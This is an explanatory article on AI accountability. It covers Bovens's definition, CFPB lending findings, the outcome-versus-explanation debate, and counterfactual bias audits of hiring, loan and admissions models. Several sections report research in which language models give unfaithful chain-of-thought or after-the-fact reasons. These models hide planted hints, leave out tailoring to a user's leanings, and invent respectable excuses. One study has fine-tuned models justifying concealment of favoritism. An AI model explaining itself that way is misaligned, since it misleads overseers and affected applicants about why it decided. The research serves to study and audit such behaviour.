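# Holding AI systems accountable by testing their behavior and monitoring outcomes instead of relying on stated reasons

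## What accountability requires, and why an AI system's stated reasons are distrusted

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a benefit. When a decision looks wrong, people usually first ask for an explanation. Lenders can use software that picks out reasons for a credit model's refusal, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write out their reasoning at length. But researchers have found that these explanations often don't accurately describe what produced the decision. One response is to rely on them less and hold the organizations behind a system accountable by testing how it behaves, comparing its results across groups, keeping records and penalizing bad outcomes. Critics answer that nobody can fix an error, or fairly blame anyone for it, without knowing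 why it happened.

### Actors and forums

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or a company, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" often loosely means openness, fairness or good government.

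Bovens counts more than legal penalties as consequences, including calls for a minister's resignation and the damage that bad publicity does to a career. He also includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but whose findings a parliament can act on. Consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Bovens does not accept transparency as a substitute for accountability, since an organization can publish a great deal about itself without any particular forum examining it.

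A forum therefore needs information about what the actor did, a standard to judge it by, and the power, its own or borrowed, to enforce its judgment. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, points out that accountability procedures verify whether an actor has complied with a standard but cannot supply the standard itself. If a lender and its critics disagree about whether it owes different groups equal approval rates, disclosing more about the lender's model will not settle the matter. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, states that there is no accountability without sanction. Kun also adds a step that most accounts leave out: the sanction should lead to changes in the AI system, because the purpose of accountability is to protect people from the next bad decision.

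An AI model cannot pay damages or appear before a judge, so in practice the accountable actors are the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, the organization that uses it to make or support decisions. Lechterman notes that some philosophers would still call the system itself accountable because people can modify or delete it. Bovens's definition of accountability includes a duty to explain. That duty falls on the organization and covers the organization's own conduct, including why it chose the model, what tests it ran, and what it did about complaints. A lender might fulfill much of that duty without being able to say how its model weighed a particular application.

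*Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) argues that public debate has focused too much on the opacity of algorithms and too little on who must answer to whom. It cites a principle of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, that institutions should answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use even if they cannot feasibly explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. The association's next principle still encourages institutions to produce explanations.

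### Three things called "reasons"

Suppose a lender rejects a car loan application because of a model's score and sends the applicant a letter citing a short credit history. The short credit history is the lender's *stated reason*, meaning the explanation that a system or its operator gives for a decision. A language model's written reasoning is also a stated reason.

The *operative factors* are the features of the application or the model that actually made the difference to the decision. If credit history counted for little, and the same applicant would have got the loan with a different address, then the address was an operative factor, even if no one mentions it. The *justification* is the lender's defense of the refusal, or of using the model at all, for instance that the model predicts defaults accurately.

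A lender can refuse an applicant because of a factor it should not use, or send a refusal letter that misreports the factors it used, and either problem can occur without the other. Examiners from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator of consumer lending, described both problems in the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). Under the rules they applied, a refusal letter must accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". The CFPB's official commentary adds that the letter need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

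Some of the car lenders under examination used models with more than a thousand input variables. They had not validated their method of selecting reasons for the letters, so the stated reasons may have been inaccurate. Examiners also found a problem that more accurate letters would not have fixed. Lenders lacked clear business justifications for keeping inputs that their own analysis had marked as most predictive of protected traits, such as race, sex and age.

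### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

A language model usually states its reasons in a *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer, which read like a transcript of the decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call such text faithful only if it identifies the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they led to it, and they collect evidence that it is often unfaithful. For example, when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying digits. The researchers traced the model's internal computation and found that it had relied in part on something closer to a lookup table, which its description left out.

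Experimenters more often work from the outside, by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought and released for others to run. Each model answered every question first without help and then with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young attributed that answer to a Stanford professor in one hint and to the model itself, in an earlier conversation, in another. Other hints presented it as part of a grading key. Young counted a hint as influential when the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one, then used a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

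Across 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. It also varied by type of hint, from 35.5% for a supposed earlier answer to 79.4% for a hint that claimed to come from a stolen answer key. People who see only the final answer are less likely to learn about the hint. A rough keyword count found references to it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers.

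These figures vary with the classification method and the experiment. A second method of classifying the same cases put the overall rate at 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, but 39% in an earlier one with less explicit hints. Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's reasoning omits a hint. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), sampled the reasoning for each question repeatedly. With the professor hint, one small model's score on their measure of faithfulness rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 samples, which suggests that many of the single chains were incomplete rather than false. Two other models stayed below 0.5, and with some other hints extra samples made little difference. The distinction may be little help to a refused applicant, since the record of a decision will normally contain one chain of thought, and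 an account that omits the decisive factor is misleading whatever the cause of the omission.

The problem persists in newer models and more realistic settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They also gave the models material that revealed the user's leanings. This material appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, as it might when an AI assistant looks through someone's email. It either summarized the preference explicitly or left the model to infer it from raw messages and notes.

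The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought behind answers that followed the user's preference recorded a decision to tailor them. In all 15 models, it did so 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message, and less often when the preference was implicit. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in unrecorded tailoring between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four.

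Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read transcripts from eight of the models and pick out the tailored answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could see the chain of thought. Removing the chain of thought lowered its score by at most about 0.02, so the written reasoning added very little to what it could detect from the answers alone.

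Asking a model for its reasons afterwards is no safer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models draw up lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning that told them to leave out an obvious candidate, such as Einstein. These candidates appeared more than 99% of the time without the insertion, and between 7% and 44% of the time with it, depending on the model and the wording. Changing the reasoning text therefore changed the answers.

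The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing. Depending on the model, the replies cited the planted reason in 1% to 18% of cases when it was outrageous (a hatred of humans) and in 14% to 71% when it was superficially reasonable. Otherwise the models mostly gave an unrelated, respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Because the researchers wrote the planted reason themselves, these rates may not apply to reasoning that a model generates unaided, but they show how readily a model can give a fluent explanation unconnected to the known cause.

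The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often cannot identify what influenced their judgments and offer plausible reasons instead. With an AI system, however, an investigator has the advantage of being able to rerun the same decision any number of times with one detail changed.

### Four substitutes and five jobs

*Counterfactual testing* changes one feature of an input, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the decision changes. It requires only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which didn't change how the code worked, cut the errors to 1 in 30. The test showed that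 the misleading names contributed to the errors, without relying on the model's own account. Testers can use the same method to look for hidden factors in the screening of job applicants.

An *outcome audit* uses records of a system's decisions to compare its results across groups of people. The CFPB's examiners did this with credit card lenders and found disproportionately negative outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. They then used automated tools to search for alternative models. For most of the models under review, they found alternatives that appeared able to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

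*Logs* are records, made at the time, of a system's inputs, outputs and human interventions. The European Union's AI Act includes requirements to keep them. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) separate auditability from explainability because outsiders with adequate records can check a system against a standard even if its inner workings remain obscure, though they think explanations help.

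The remaining substitute is *consequences* for developers and deployers, such as fines, damages or court orders. These give an organization a motive to find out what is wrong with its system and fix it before a forum asks about it, though they yield no information by themselves.

Holding someone to account for an automated decision involves five tasks: detecting a fault, finding its cause, correcting it, assigning blame, and letting an affected person contest the decision. Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. In the car loan case, comparing approval rates might reveal a fault without showing which of a thousand variables caused it. The lender might then correct the disparity by switching to another model without ever finding the cause, though philosophers dispute how far correction can go without that knowledge. Blame could depend on whether the lender tested the model before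 using it, which its records may show. Fair approval rates across a population are little help to an applicant whose own file contains a mistake, because that person has to know which entry to dispute to contest the refusal.

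## The argument for judging AI by outcomes, and the objection that correcting errors needs reasons

Philosophers who disagree about whether people can correct errors without knowing their causes usually start with the broader question of whether anyone should use an AI system for serious decisions if nobody can explain its outputs. Some think so, provided the results are good enough. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, collects their arguments and tries to answer them while granting their assumption that only results matter. By an explanation he means a correct statement of the factors that led a system to produce one output rather than another.

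### The outcome argument

No single author defends every step of the argument, but put together it runs roughly as follows:

1. A way of making decisions is acceptable if it gets them right often enough, and at least as often as the alternatives.
2. People can find out how often a system gets decisions right by testing it, without knowing how it works.
3. They can also find out from its results whether it treats groups unfairly, and reduce the unfairness.
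4. Insisting on explanations has a price, because it may rule out the most accurate systems.
5. Organizations may therefore use an opaque system that performs well enough, even when the stakes are high.

Buijsman traces the opening premise to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. An individual verdict is then justified because the court followed the procedure, even if the verdict is wrong.

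The most persuasive examples come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Confident explanations have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons long favored radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed they were wrong. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London concluded that opacity is normal in medical decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) summarizes him as also concluding that it is misguided to demand an explanation of every automated decision. London also warned, in a passage that Buijsman quotes, that putting explainability ahead of accuracy can hurt patients "whose diseases go undiagnosed".

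London confined that warning to fields where people know little about the underlying causes. The analogy with lending or hiring is also limited, because a drug trial shows whether the patients who took the drug did better than those who did not, while a lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. The lender therefore has much poorer evidence that its refusals were right. It is also unclear whether making systems explainable reduces their accuracy. Buijsman cites several studies that looked for such a trade-off and found no clear one.

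Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what entitles a doctor to believe an output that nobody can trace. They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that the doctor is entitled to believe a dose is right because the program is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this position computational reliabilism. In its formal version, the next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those from an unreliable system that has been lucky so far.

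A good track record is therefore not enough, since luck can produce one. Durán and Jongsma also want developers to check the program against known solutions and experimental data, and to test whether its results depend on quirks of the model. They require experts to endorse the program too. Buijsman points out that the endorsement requirement would exclude a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces, however well it scored in tests, because experts do not regard faces as evidence of criminality.

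Durán and Jongsma doubt that software for explaining AI systems can replace this kind of evidence. Such software is a second program that reports which features mattered to the first, and a doctor who cannot check the first program usually cannot check the second. But they don't claim that reliability settles what to do. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, two doctors who both put safety first may act differently. One may give antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this case compelling but still see reasons for fear, the first being that someone can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it.

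Reliability can also change from one place to another. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer center and a Copenhagen hospital. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote thinks that opacity in medical models matters mainly when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the setting where its developers tested it, or harder for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together.

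Accuracy alone would not satisfy someone worried about discrimination. Maya Krishnan, another philosopher who favors judging AI by outcomes, answered this worry in 2020. According to Buijsman, she holds that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, and that developers have ways to reduce it without an explainable model. CFPB examiners took a similar approach when they searched for less discriminatory credit card models. This method requires many decisions, some knowledge of which group each person belongs to, and agreement about which disparities are unacceptable.

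### Explaining decisions instead of systems

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to the demand for explainable AI on different grounds. We ask people to explain only some of their decisions, because of the harm those decisions can do, and Robbins thinks the same should go for machines. He adds that an explanation helps someone overrule a system only if that person already knows which considerations are acceptable. Anyone who knows that, he argues, can write the considerations into ordinary software and doesn't need machine learning.

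That last step does not follow, because a loan officer can recognize skin color as an unacceptable consideration without being able to write down a complete rule for making good loans. Robbins also agrees only in part with those who would judge AI by outcomes. He would keep opaque machine learning out of any decision that requires an explanation, and he gives the refusal of a loan as an example.

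Taylor begins with why people want explanations, such as to check that a decision was fair or to learn how to get a better one next time. For these purposes they need to know the *difference makers*, the factors without which the decision would have gone the other way. Sometimes they also need to know why those factors count. For example, an applicant may learn that she was refused a mortgage because of her short loan history and still wonder why loan history matters. A long history could be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it could simply go along with being well off, in which case refusing her would be less fair.

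Taylor doubts that organizations can reliably supply such explanations. It may be impossible to tell which factors made the difference to a complex system's decision, and a program has no motives to report. Full explanations would also require banks, hospitals and public agencies to disclose far more than anyone ever demanded of actuaries or bank managers. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their effects. If a system consistently favors the rich, that is reason enough to act, whatever the cause. She is probably too pessimistic about systems that outsiders can query, since counterfactual testing can identify some of the deciding factors without access to the model's internals. She admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect fairness and autonomy.

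Some philosophers would still require reasons for an AI system's recommendation, but would separate them from what caused the system to make it. They argue that a patient choosing between chemotherapy and palliative care needs to know what makes one of them better for her, and that how the software arrived at its recommendation hardly matters. A second program could write the justification, and her doctor could check it against her records and wishes. This might well help the doctor judge a single recommendation, but it would be less useful for finding a fault in the software, because the justification can be sound even when the software reached the right answer by accident.

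### How people use accurate systems

In reply, Buijsman first points out that AI systems rarely make high-stakes decisions alone. A person usually has the final say, often because the law requires human oversight, so the results that matter are those of the person and the system together. These results improve only if people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which experiments suggest they are bad at doing.

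For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with the help of AI systems of varying quality. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability using data from an international test of adult skills, according to a description quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one, spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks. Big Think reports that the recruiters with the more accurate system did not improve as they went along, whereas those with the less accurate one stayed alert and got better at using it.

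Dell'Acqua explains the result with a formal model in which people gain less from paying attention as the AI improves, so its judgment replaces theirs instead of adding to it. More experienced recruiters did better than others with the 75% system but worse with the 85% one, and especially badly with a version that was always right. This was apparently because they were readier to trust their own judgment, which helps only if the system makes mistakes that a person can catch.

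People can also ignore good advice. In a 2023 experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the output of a system with 86% accuracy, and could then change their answers. They scored 53.9% with the system's help, compared with 55.5% for a control group without it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. With a system this accurate, switching in the other 28% of cases should still have raised their scores, so either they switched in the wrong cases or the system did worse than usual on the reviews they saw.

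Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't solve the problem. Ming Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when they believed it was 60% accurate. Participants adjusted in the right direction after seeing how the model actually performed, but not enough. Those who saw it get only 55% of cases right still agreed with it about 75% of the time.

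Similar problems appeared in more realistic work. In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those who used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, outperformed the control group by 40% on a product innovation task. But they did 23% worse than the control group on a business problem for which the model lacked some of the context. Consultants who received brief training in using GPT-4 did 29% worse on this problem, compared with 16% worse for those without training. Buijsman suspects that the training encouraged consultants to copy the model's output.

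Together these experiments are good evidence against treating a model's accuracy as a measure of the final result. They are much weaker evidence that anyone needs an explanation, because Dell'Acqua compared better systems with worse ones and didn't compare systems with and without explanations. A defender of the outcome argument can measure the decisions that people and systems make together and, if the people make them worse, remove the people from the process. Laws on human oversight may forbid that, but a legal ban isn't evidence that removing people would produce worse decisions.

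Buijsman concedes that there is limited direct evidence that explanations help. In most experiments, people gained little from seeing which features had influenced an output or what change would have reversed it, and they got no better at predicting what the system would do next. Buijsman infers that current methods fail to give people real understanding, and that these experiments therefore show little about what a good explanation could do. That inference is reasonable, but it leaves him relying on a handful of more encouraging studies.

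In a few of these, researchers tailored the explanations to the task so that people could check the system's answer more easily, and people then overrelied on it less often. In another, Nicolas Spatola (2024) had participants solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Participants who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. But an explanation can help someone check an answer without describing how the system found it. For example, a correct worked solution to a puzzle would help even if the chatbot had guessed the answer.

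### Correcting mistakes

Buijsman's other argument is that an organization that learns from its bad decisions may eventually get better results than one that started with a more accurate system but cannot improve it. People who judge AI by outcomes therefore ought to care about how easily people can correct a system, as well as how it performs when first used.

A loan applicant only needs to see the data in her file to find a mistake in it. But if she accepts the facts and disputes what the lender inferred from them, she cannot argue against the inference until she knows what it was, and she cannot learn that from the data or the system's accuracy rate.

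Buijsman considers a way around this that Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer proposed in 2021. Applicants would suggest a different line between approval and refusal, and a test would compare it with the one the system currently draws. Buijsman likes the idea but thinks it is hard to carry out, because nobody knows exactly where an opaque system draws its line. An applicant could point to another system that would have approved her, but that alone wouldn't justify switching to it. Unless people know what went wrong in how the first system handled her case, they cannot be confident that the other one avoids the same error.

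Supporters of judging AI by outcomes can reply that a lender could run both systems on thousands of past applications and adopt the one that makes fewer mistakes, without knowing why it does better. This would show which system was better on applications like those in the test, but it would give much less assurance about unfamiliar ones. For those, knowing the cause of the original mistake would help the lender predict when it might happen again.

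Developers face the same difficulty. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Buijsman admits that nobody had to look inside the software to understand this error, because the moon has roughly the shape and color of the light. But he believes that many errors are subtler, and argues that developers would find them easier to fix if their causes were easy to infer from the pattern of mistakes. He doesn't estimate how many errors are of each kind, and much of the dispute depends on that proportion.

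Finding an error's cause doesn't guarantee a repair either. Developers have few ways to change a neural network's behavior other than retraining it on additional or different data, and Buijsman concedes that hoping for more targeted fixes may be partly "wishful thinking". He sees some promise in mechanistic research, which isolates the parts of a network that produce a given behavior. Researchers can change the behavior by altering those parts, though not always in the way they intended.

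Retraining often depends on a diagnosis too. An engineer who adds pictures of the moon to the training data already has a hypothesis about what caused the errors. The engineer can form that hypothesis from the errors alone and test it by showing the system more moons. So Buijsman may be right that lasting repairs require knowing the causes, even if the system's own explanations don't help find them.

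### Where an opaque system is still acceptable

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite all these difficulties, nobody can object to it on the basis of outcomes. He also has arguments that would still apply in that case, about people's ability to speak up for themselves and the legitimacy of power over them. He advises giving opaque systems jobs in which a person can explain the final decision without mentioning the system.

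Buijsman describes a system for suspected sepsis that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, leaving clinicians to make the diagnosis from test results they understand. He also describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough, while an employee examines the rest without AI assistance. Anyone whose claim is rejected can get an explanation from the employee who made the decision. The only justification for the automated approvals is the system's reliability, which Buijsman considers sufficient because nobody needs to contest them.

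This arrangement suits an insurer that can pay many of its claims without much thought. It is less useful to an employer that receives thousands of applications for a few jobs, because the employer wants software to avoid reading the applications it will reject.

### Stated reasons as commitments

A stated reason might be worth having even if it didn't help cause the decision, because other people can hold the organization to it. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and cites her short credit history. If the lender approves other people with equally short histories and similar finances, or gives her the same reason again after she has built up a long history, she has grounds for complaint even if she knows nothing about the model. This fits Bovens's definition of accountability.

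Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (*Follow the Norm*, 2026) take a similar approach to language models. They accept that a model may write its rationale after the fact, but they want auditors to treat it as "accountable testimony", which can reveal the model's priorities and help trace bad behavior to its training. A commitment goes further than testimony because it creates an expectation about future conduct. Their experiments give some evidence on whether a model's rationale could support a commitment.

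The researchers gave three small open-weight models extra training on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, taken from a dataset that draws on Reddit discussions. One version of each model learned the original rules, and another learned self-interested opposites that GPT-5-mini wrote. The models then faced 100 dilemmas. In some, an AI administrator discovered that favoritism had decided a selection and had to choose between silently processing the decision and leaking the evidence to the person who lost out. The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model.

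Two of the researchers classified a sample of the rationales. Without a special prompt, the original version of Meta's LLaMA-3.2-11B appealed to safety rules in 40% of its rationales and to moral principles in another 40%. After training on the self-interested rules, it gave self-interested justifications 85% of the time, often about protecting someone's reputation. A prompt stressing honesty and fairness eliminated these, and a prompt with the opposite message produced them in 85% of the original model's rationales. Each of these percentages comes from only about 20 responses. The effect of the training also varied by model. Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B still gave mostly moral rationales after the same training.

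Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model's recognition of a moral rule does not predict whether it will follow the rule, but their data are less clear-cut. Two automated judges compared the rule LLaMA stated with the action it chose in 1,819 responses from each version of the model. By the main judge's scores, the action conflicted with the stated rule in about 1% of the original model's responses, 25% of those from the version trained on the original rules, and 18% of those from the version trained on the opposite rules. The two judges agreed only weakly on this measure. The comparison was also limited to single responses, so it did not test whether a commitment holds from one decision to the next.

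The effect of the prompts does more to undermine the idea that a model can commit itself to anything. A deployer can change the standing instructions in a minute, and the model's justifications may change with them. But the deployer chose those instructions, will still be there for the next applicant, and can pay a penalty. Nguyen and colleagues likewise spread accountability across the people who select the data, train the model and configure it. A model's rationale can therefore work as a commitment only when an organization adopts it as its own.

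Even then, the reason has to be specific enough to compare with other decisions. A lender that says only "You did not meet our criteria" has committed itself to almost nothing. The comparison also requires other people's files, which an applicant normally cannot see. A lender could demand a longer credit history from one group than from another and still send each refused applicant a letter that looked sensible. Polished rationales may make this unequal treatment harder to notice. In the experiments, the models trained on self-interested rules stated their positions most explicitly, and LLaMA used the language of "setting boundaries" to defend hiding information.

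Holding a lender to its stated reason can let an applicant contest that reason and a court judge it, but an engineer cannot use the reason to find what to repair if it had nothing to do with the decision.

### What each side predicts

These positions lead to different expectations about what happens when automated decisions go wrong. If the outcome argument is right, testers and regulators should be able to detect unfair treatment by submitting altered applications and examining records of decisions. Organizations that face audits or penalties should then be able to reduce it by adjusting or replacing their systems, and the improvement should last even if no one discovers the cause. The argument would be weaker if organizations met their targets while the harm continued in a form the targets did not measure.

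If Buijsman is right, repairs made without a diagnosis will often fail in new situations, and the same faults will return. When a repair lasts, someone will usually have found the cause first. If developers permanently removed a subtle fault by retraining and checking the results, without ever understanding it, that would be some evidence against his view.

If stated reasons work as commitments, applicants, regulators and courts should make progress by comparing what an organization said with what it did, without first determining whether the stated reason was the real one.

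Investigators can find the cause of an error by reading logs or changing inputs, without any explanation from the system. If they needed to know the cause to make a lasting repair, Buijsman would be right that correction depends on knowing why an error happened, but that would give no reason to trust a system's own account of its decisions.

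## Language models that screen applicants: testing with altered applications

### From employers to models

Counterfactual testing is older than the AI systems people now test with it. British researchers were sending employers applications from invented candidates by 1970, and an American field experiment later made the method famous. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) describe that experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They usually sent four résumés per ad, randomly giving two of them names common among White Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other two names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington.

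Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain the gap. It was about as large as the benefit of eight extra years of experience. Employers whose ads promised equal opportunity treated applicants with Black names no better than other employers did.

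Bertrand and Mullainathan learned this without asking any employer for a reason. But they could say little about a particular employer, who saw each résumé only once and under one name. A manager who called Emily and not Lakisha might have done so because the rest of Emily's résumé was better. A tester can give a language model the same résumé under both names, then repeat this with thousands of other résumés, and so examine a single decision-maker closely.

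*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, and was asked for a one-word decision on whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 models released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

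An employer that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with a newer model would therefore have removed a bias toward White names without knowing its cause. But many of the newer models would have introduced a bias in the opposite direction.

### Searching for factors that nobody listed

Gao and colleagues decided in advance to test race and gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that also proposes what to test. It looks for factors that affect a model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasoning, and it needs only black-box access to the model. They applied it to three tasks, using 1,336 résumés with a job description, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

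The system first sorts the applications for a task into ten groups of similar ones and shows a language model three from each group. The model lists features that might sway a biased reader, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the writing. Its list is a guess, because it is not shown the decisions. For each feature, the model also writes instructions for making it more prominent and for removing or reversing it.

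A second model follows these instructions to produce two versions of each application. A third checks a sample of the pairs for other differences that could affect the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues discard a candidate factor unless at least 75% of its sampled pairs pass this check.

Next, the model under test decides on each original application and writes out its reasoning. If the model cites a factor as a reason for its decision in more than 30% of cases, the system drops that factor because the model already discloses it. The system then runs the paired test on the remaining factors, starting with 200 pairs and adding increasingly large batches. It stops testing a factor early if the evidence for an effect is overwhelming or if further testing looks very unlikely to show one.

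Finally, another model reads the reasoning for the pairs in which the decision changed, and drops the factor if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of them. On 100 examples, this checker agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, and its mistakes were more often factors it marked as cited when the annotators did not. The threshold is lenient, since a model could leave a factor out of its reasoning in two-thirds of the changed decisions and the system would still treat the factor as stated.

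### How the paired test works

Pairs that receive the same decision twice reveal no difference in treatment. McNemar's test, which both research teams used, therefore looks only at the pairs in which the decision flipped and asks whether they flipped more often in one direction. If *b* pairs flipped in favor of one version and *c* in favor of the other, the statistic in its simplest form is:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

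In a hypothetical test, a model reviews 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differ only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approves only the applicant from a minority religion in 224 pairs and only the applicant from the majority religion in 131. The approval rate is therefore higher for minority applicants by 93 out of 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points. If religion made no difference, the 355 pairs with different decisions should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test statistic is 93² / 355, or about 24.4, and a value that high would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

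For a single test, researchers usually treat a statistic above 3.84 as significant, because chance alone exceeds that value only 5% of the time. But testing 84 factors that have no effect would produce about four false alarms on average. Arcuschin and colleagues guard against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of factors tested. When the system tested Claude Sonnet 4 on loans, 84 candidate factors reached the paired test, so each was allowed about a 0.06% chance of a false alarm. This raises the threshold to about 11.8, which the illustrative result would still easily exceed.

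McNemar's test detects treatment that favors one group, but it can miss arbitrary treatment. If the same 355 flips had split 178 to 177, the statistic would be almost zero, even though one decision in seven had changed. An applicant who lost an interview because of her name would still have a complaint, even if someone else gained one for the same reason. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. With random variation in its answers switched off, changing the name flipped its decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of these flips canceled out, leaving the gap of 3.01 points.

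A single flip can also mislead in the opposite way. Arcuschin and colleagues let the model's answers vary randomly and collected one answer per version, so some decisions would have changed even if the text had not. Their results support claims about how a model treats applicants in general. A tester would have to run both versions of one person's application many times to show that a factor decided that person's case.

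### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025. The table shows the factors that significantly shifted the models' decisions but rarely appeared in their reasoning. Each number is the advantage, in percentage points, for the group or feature named. A range means the system found the same bias through several differently worded tests.

| Model | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
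|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Black-associated names 3.3 | Women 2.1; fluent English 3.5; formal tone 3.3 | Minority applicants 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Women 5.0 | Fluent English 4.8; formal tone 4.4 | Minority applicants 4.7–5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women 2.9 | Women 2.7–2.8; fluent English 2.1 | Women 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Women 2.8–3.0; Black applicants 2.8–3.4 | Women 1.5–1.7 | Women 2.6–2.7; minority applicants 2.6–2.9 |
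| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black-associated names 2.7–3.1 | Women 2.1 | None |
| QwQ-32B | Women 3.1–3.7; Black applicants 3.5–5.1; Spanish speakers 4.0 | Women 2.2; minority applicants 2.0–2.2 | Women 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Women 2.8–5.1; Black-associated names 3.0–3.7 | Minority applicants 3.7–6.0; minority religions 3.7 | Minority applicants 4.6 |

Every gender shift favored women, and every racial or ethnic shift favored minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training meant to stop models from disadvantaging these groups may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

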